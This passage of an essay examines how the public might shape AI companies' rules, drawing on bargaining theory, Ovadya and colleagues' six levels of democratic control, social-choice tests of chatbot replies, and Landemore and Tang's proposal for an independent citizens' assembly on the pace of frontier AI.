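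| | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | GAC | Nash's product, with the existing wording as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 90% | 60% | 0.54 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Second wording | 70% | 75% | 0.525 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| Existing wording | 20% | 50% | | |

GAC ranks the first wording higher. Nash's rule ranks the second higher, because half of group B already likes the existing wording and the first wording improves on that only a little. Zero is a convenient starting point for GAC's score, but no participant would have ended up there if the groups had failed to agree, because Claude already had a constitution.

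Participants also could not offer to support one statement in return for support on another, because Polis scores each statement separately. In a negotiation, a group that cares most about privacy might accept the other group's principle on individual liberty in exchange for a strong privacy rule.

A group can block a statement by disagreeing with it, much as the proportional veto core lets a large enough group block an option. But this power comes from the organisers' counting rule and applies to one statement at a time. Even if a whole group had rejected every statement, Anthropic could still have released a chatbot.

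### The developer has the last word

In most of these exercises, the developer is the party that loses little by walking away. Suppose a company's own draft of the rules is worth 10 to the company and 2 to the participants, and the company will use that draft if the consultation fails, so the disagreement point is (10, 2). The participants can then win only changes that leave the company no worse off. They have nothing to withhold except their answers, but a consultation may still achieve something, because the company may not know what people want and may value their trust.

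Companies have been open about this. For the 2023 exercise on AI risks, OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience". According to Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, this meant joining the roundtable, considering the report and responding to it. OpenAI did not promise to carry out any of the report's six recommendations, which included creating tests for overreliance on AI.

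In the 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". The reviewers weighed the crowd's preferences against OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks the data could not show, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. They were also less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants and acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

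Some of these are good reasons to refuse. The participants judged single replies, and nobody had asked them to consider what would happen if a chatbot gave the same reply to millions of people. But the company whose rules were in question also decided whether the reasons were good enough.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that many changes to the company's rules since the first version came from public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", though it does not list which changes came from which source. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI adds that staff can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. If anyone bargains over the Model Spec, these employees probably do, since they, unlike the public, can block a change.

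Anthropic's public constitution had less lasting effect. Anthropic trained a research model on it but did not commit to using it in later models. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause from the constitution to train a released model.

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new constitution that it calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five named authors, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. It does not mention a public vote or assembly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public.

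Anthropic says that publishing the constitution lets people give useful feedback, but the company decides what to do with it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* explains that, under the constitution, Anthropic's instructions take precedence over those of the businesses that build on Claude, whose instructions take precedence over users' requests.

### Six levels of democratic control

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for how much power an authority, such as a company or a regulator, has handed over. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

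| Level | What the democratic process does | Who can refuse the result |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | There is no result to refuse |
| L1 | Informs the authority | The authority, for any reason |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | The authority, by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Produces a binding decision | Nobody, if the decision is feasible and within the agreed scope |
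| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, and binds | As at L3 |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | Only other bodies within a democratic system of checks |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements. The same process could have reached L3 if Anthropic had made a binding promise to adopt the result. Meta's forums on chatbots are also at L1. OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec fits the same definition of L1, because OpenAI chose the questions and could reject any answer.

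L4 already exists elsewhere in the industry. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, although its broader policy advice is not binding. The board's designers did not try to make it representative of the public, so a company can reach a high level by giving up power without transferring it to the public.

The framework has separate criteria for the quality of a process, such as whether participants are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. Moving a poor process to a higher level could bind everyone to a bad decision. The voting rule also matters more at L3 than at L1, because a binding vote gives participants a reason to exaggerate their ratings or submit false rankings.

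A company could hand over only some of its power, for example by making a result binding for two years or on only one subject. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision greatly affects people who can't easily opt out. They note that switching to another chatbot is often hard, especially when a company has built one into its devices, so users' threat to switch is weaker than it may seem.

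### Judging the chatbot by its answers

Even a binding constitution might not change how a model behaves. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose judging the finished system as if it were a voting rule. They write its behaviour as

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is the user's request, each P is one stakeholder's stated preferences, and Y is the reply. For a fixed request, the possible replies are the candidates and the system picks the winner. In social choice theory, a rule that picks a winner from people's preferences is a social choice function.

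They leave the developer out of the list of stakeholders because it has the power to choose the function f, while each stakeholder supplies only one of the inputs. By this standard, many AI systems are worse than a dictatorship, because a dictatorial rule is based on one voter's preferences, while these systems don't take anyone's into account.

Bachmann and colleagues then turn conditions from voting theory into tests. *Participation* requires that nobody gets a worse reply because they stated their preferences. *Unanimity* requires that the system never gives a reply when everybody prefers another one it could have given. A complicated system will sometimes fail, so the researcher would run many requests and count the failures. *Anonymity*, or equal treatment of stakeholders, is a poor test by itself because a system can pass it by ignoring everyone.

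One test is to compare the reply that takes account of people's preferences with the reply the system would have given without them. If everyone prefers the second, something has gone wrong. Anthropic could have run a version of this test by showing participants its two models' responses to the request for a scary story. If they all preferred the story to the refusal, the public constitution would have failed on that request, even though every principle in it had passed the vote.

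This approach would measure what participants ultimately care about, but researchers would have to infer people's preferences between replies from much less information, probably with another model. A system that chose replies by people's stated preferences would also be subject to theorems about voting rules, including the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem if it always picked the same reply from the same preferences.

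Bachmann and colleagues also want people to make collective decisions earlier, starting with whether anyone should build the system at all. For example, stakeholders might agree beforehand on the most bias they would accept in a program that screens job applications. If each proposed a number and the organisers took the median, an extreme proposal would have little effect. Exceeding that limit in testing would block the program's release, which would give the public a real power to refuse.

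### Leverage and threat advantage

Some critics think consultation without such a power is worth little. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions in private, without political accountability. He cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. One Project's *How to Make AI* argues that the public should set AI's rules by democratic deliberation and own governing stakes in powerful AI companies. As owners, people could refuse a decision without relying on the company's goodwill.

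Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but thinks its exact form needs more work. The most important detail is probably whether the council could veto a company's constitution.

The obvious objection to bargaining is that leverage is unequal. In the example with the other supplier, the school system got its preferred rules because it could switch suppliers, which has no bearing on how a chatbot ought to behave. A student who depends on a free chatbot has no such alternative. If everyone affected bargained over the rules, large customers and governments would have far more influence than the student.

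John Rawls made this objection in *Justice as Fairness* (1958), in reply to an example from R. B. Braithwaite. A pianist and a trumpeter live in flats with thin walls and must divide the evenings between them. If they can't agree, both will play at once. The trumpeter prefers that noise to silence, but the pianist doesn't. The trumpeter therefore has less to fear from a failure to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him more evenings. Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a principle of fairness.

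I find that the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

The critics want the public to have power over the developer, while Rawls objects to some parties having more power than others over the terms. A binding vote or assembly can give the public that power without the inequality Rawls objects to. The result limits what the developer can do, and because each participant has one vote and has to give reasons, those with better alternatives to an agreement gain no extra influence over the terms.

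Bargaining has one advantage over a simple vote, which is that people who care about different things can trade. But giving everyone an equal budget of voting tokens allows something similar without requiring threats.

Equal votes cannot explain why a powerful company would agree to be bound by the result. Some outside pressure, from law, owners, customers or rival companies, has to make refusing worse for the company than accepting.

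### An assembly outside the laboratories

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang address this problem for a larger question, the speed of AI development. They think a citizens' assembly could slow the race if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of the leading laboratories and national governments.

They wrote in September 2026, shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace. They argue that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because each fears that a rival will race ahead, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. They call this a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare, a smaller but certain meal.

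Some invented numbers show how this works. Each entry is what a laboratory gets, depending on its own choice and its rival's:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory slows down | 5 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

A laboratory does best to slow down if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so it should slow down whenever p is more than one half. Nobody has to force it to slow down, but it needs good evidence about whether its rival will.

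If racing alone were worth 6 instead of 3, racing would be the best choice whatever the rival did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, which trust would not solve. Landemore and Tang reject this model because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expected a short lead to bring lasting military advantage might disagree, and much of Landemore and Tang's case depends on who is right.

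Landemore and Tang think laboratories need a way to verify what rivals are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. The laboratories have promised to admit outside evaluators. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators whom a laboratory engages, and who apply its own risk thresholds, can reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The same reasoning applies to a public consultation that a developer organises about its own chatbot.

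An assembly can be independent and still have no power to enforce its decisions. In her essay on a global constitution for AI, Landemore compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners invoke. She adds that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for chips and computing power.

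In bargaining terms, these penalties worsen the disagreement point for anyone who refuses. They would have the same effect as removing the school system's other supplier, which moved the result from B to A. But governments and companies would have to impose them, and those with the most chips could withhold the most. The most powerful might then decide who has to obey the rules, even if equal participants had written them. For example, a government could punish only breaches of the rules it liked.

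Landemore would start with a quick consultation through the AI companies' chatbots, because no other channel can reach hundreds of millions of people in the same week. Live online discussions and then citizens' assemblies could correct the first draft, and the United Nations would convene a final global assembly so that the companies did not control the process. She accepts that the early stage has limited legitimacy, partly because the models' values may distort their summaries.

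*AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, questions the emphasis on randomly selected assemblies and recommends paying more attention to enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly meets for a limited time, while a developer can revise its rules every few months. Unless some lasting body monitors the developer after the assembly ends, the developer could accept the result and later drop it without anyone having the standing to object.
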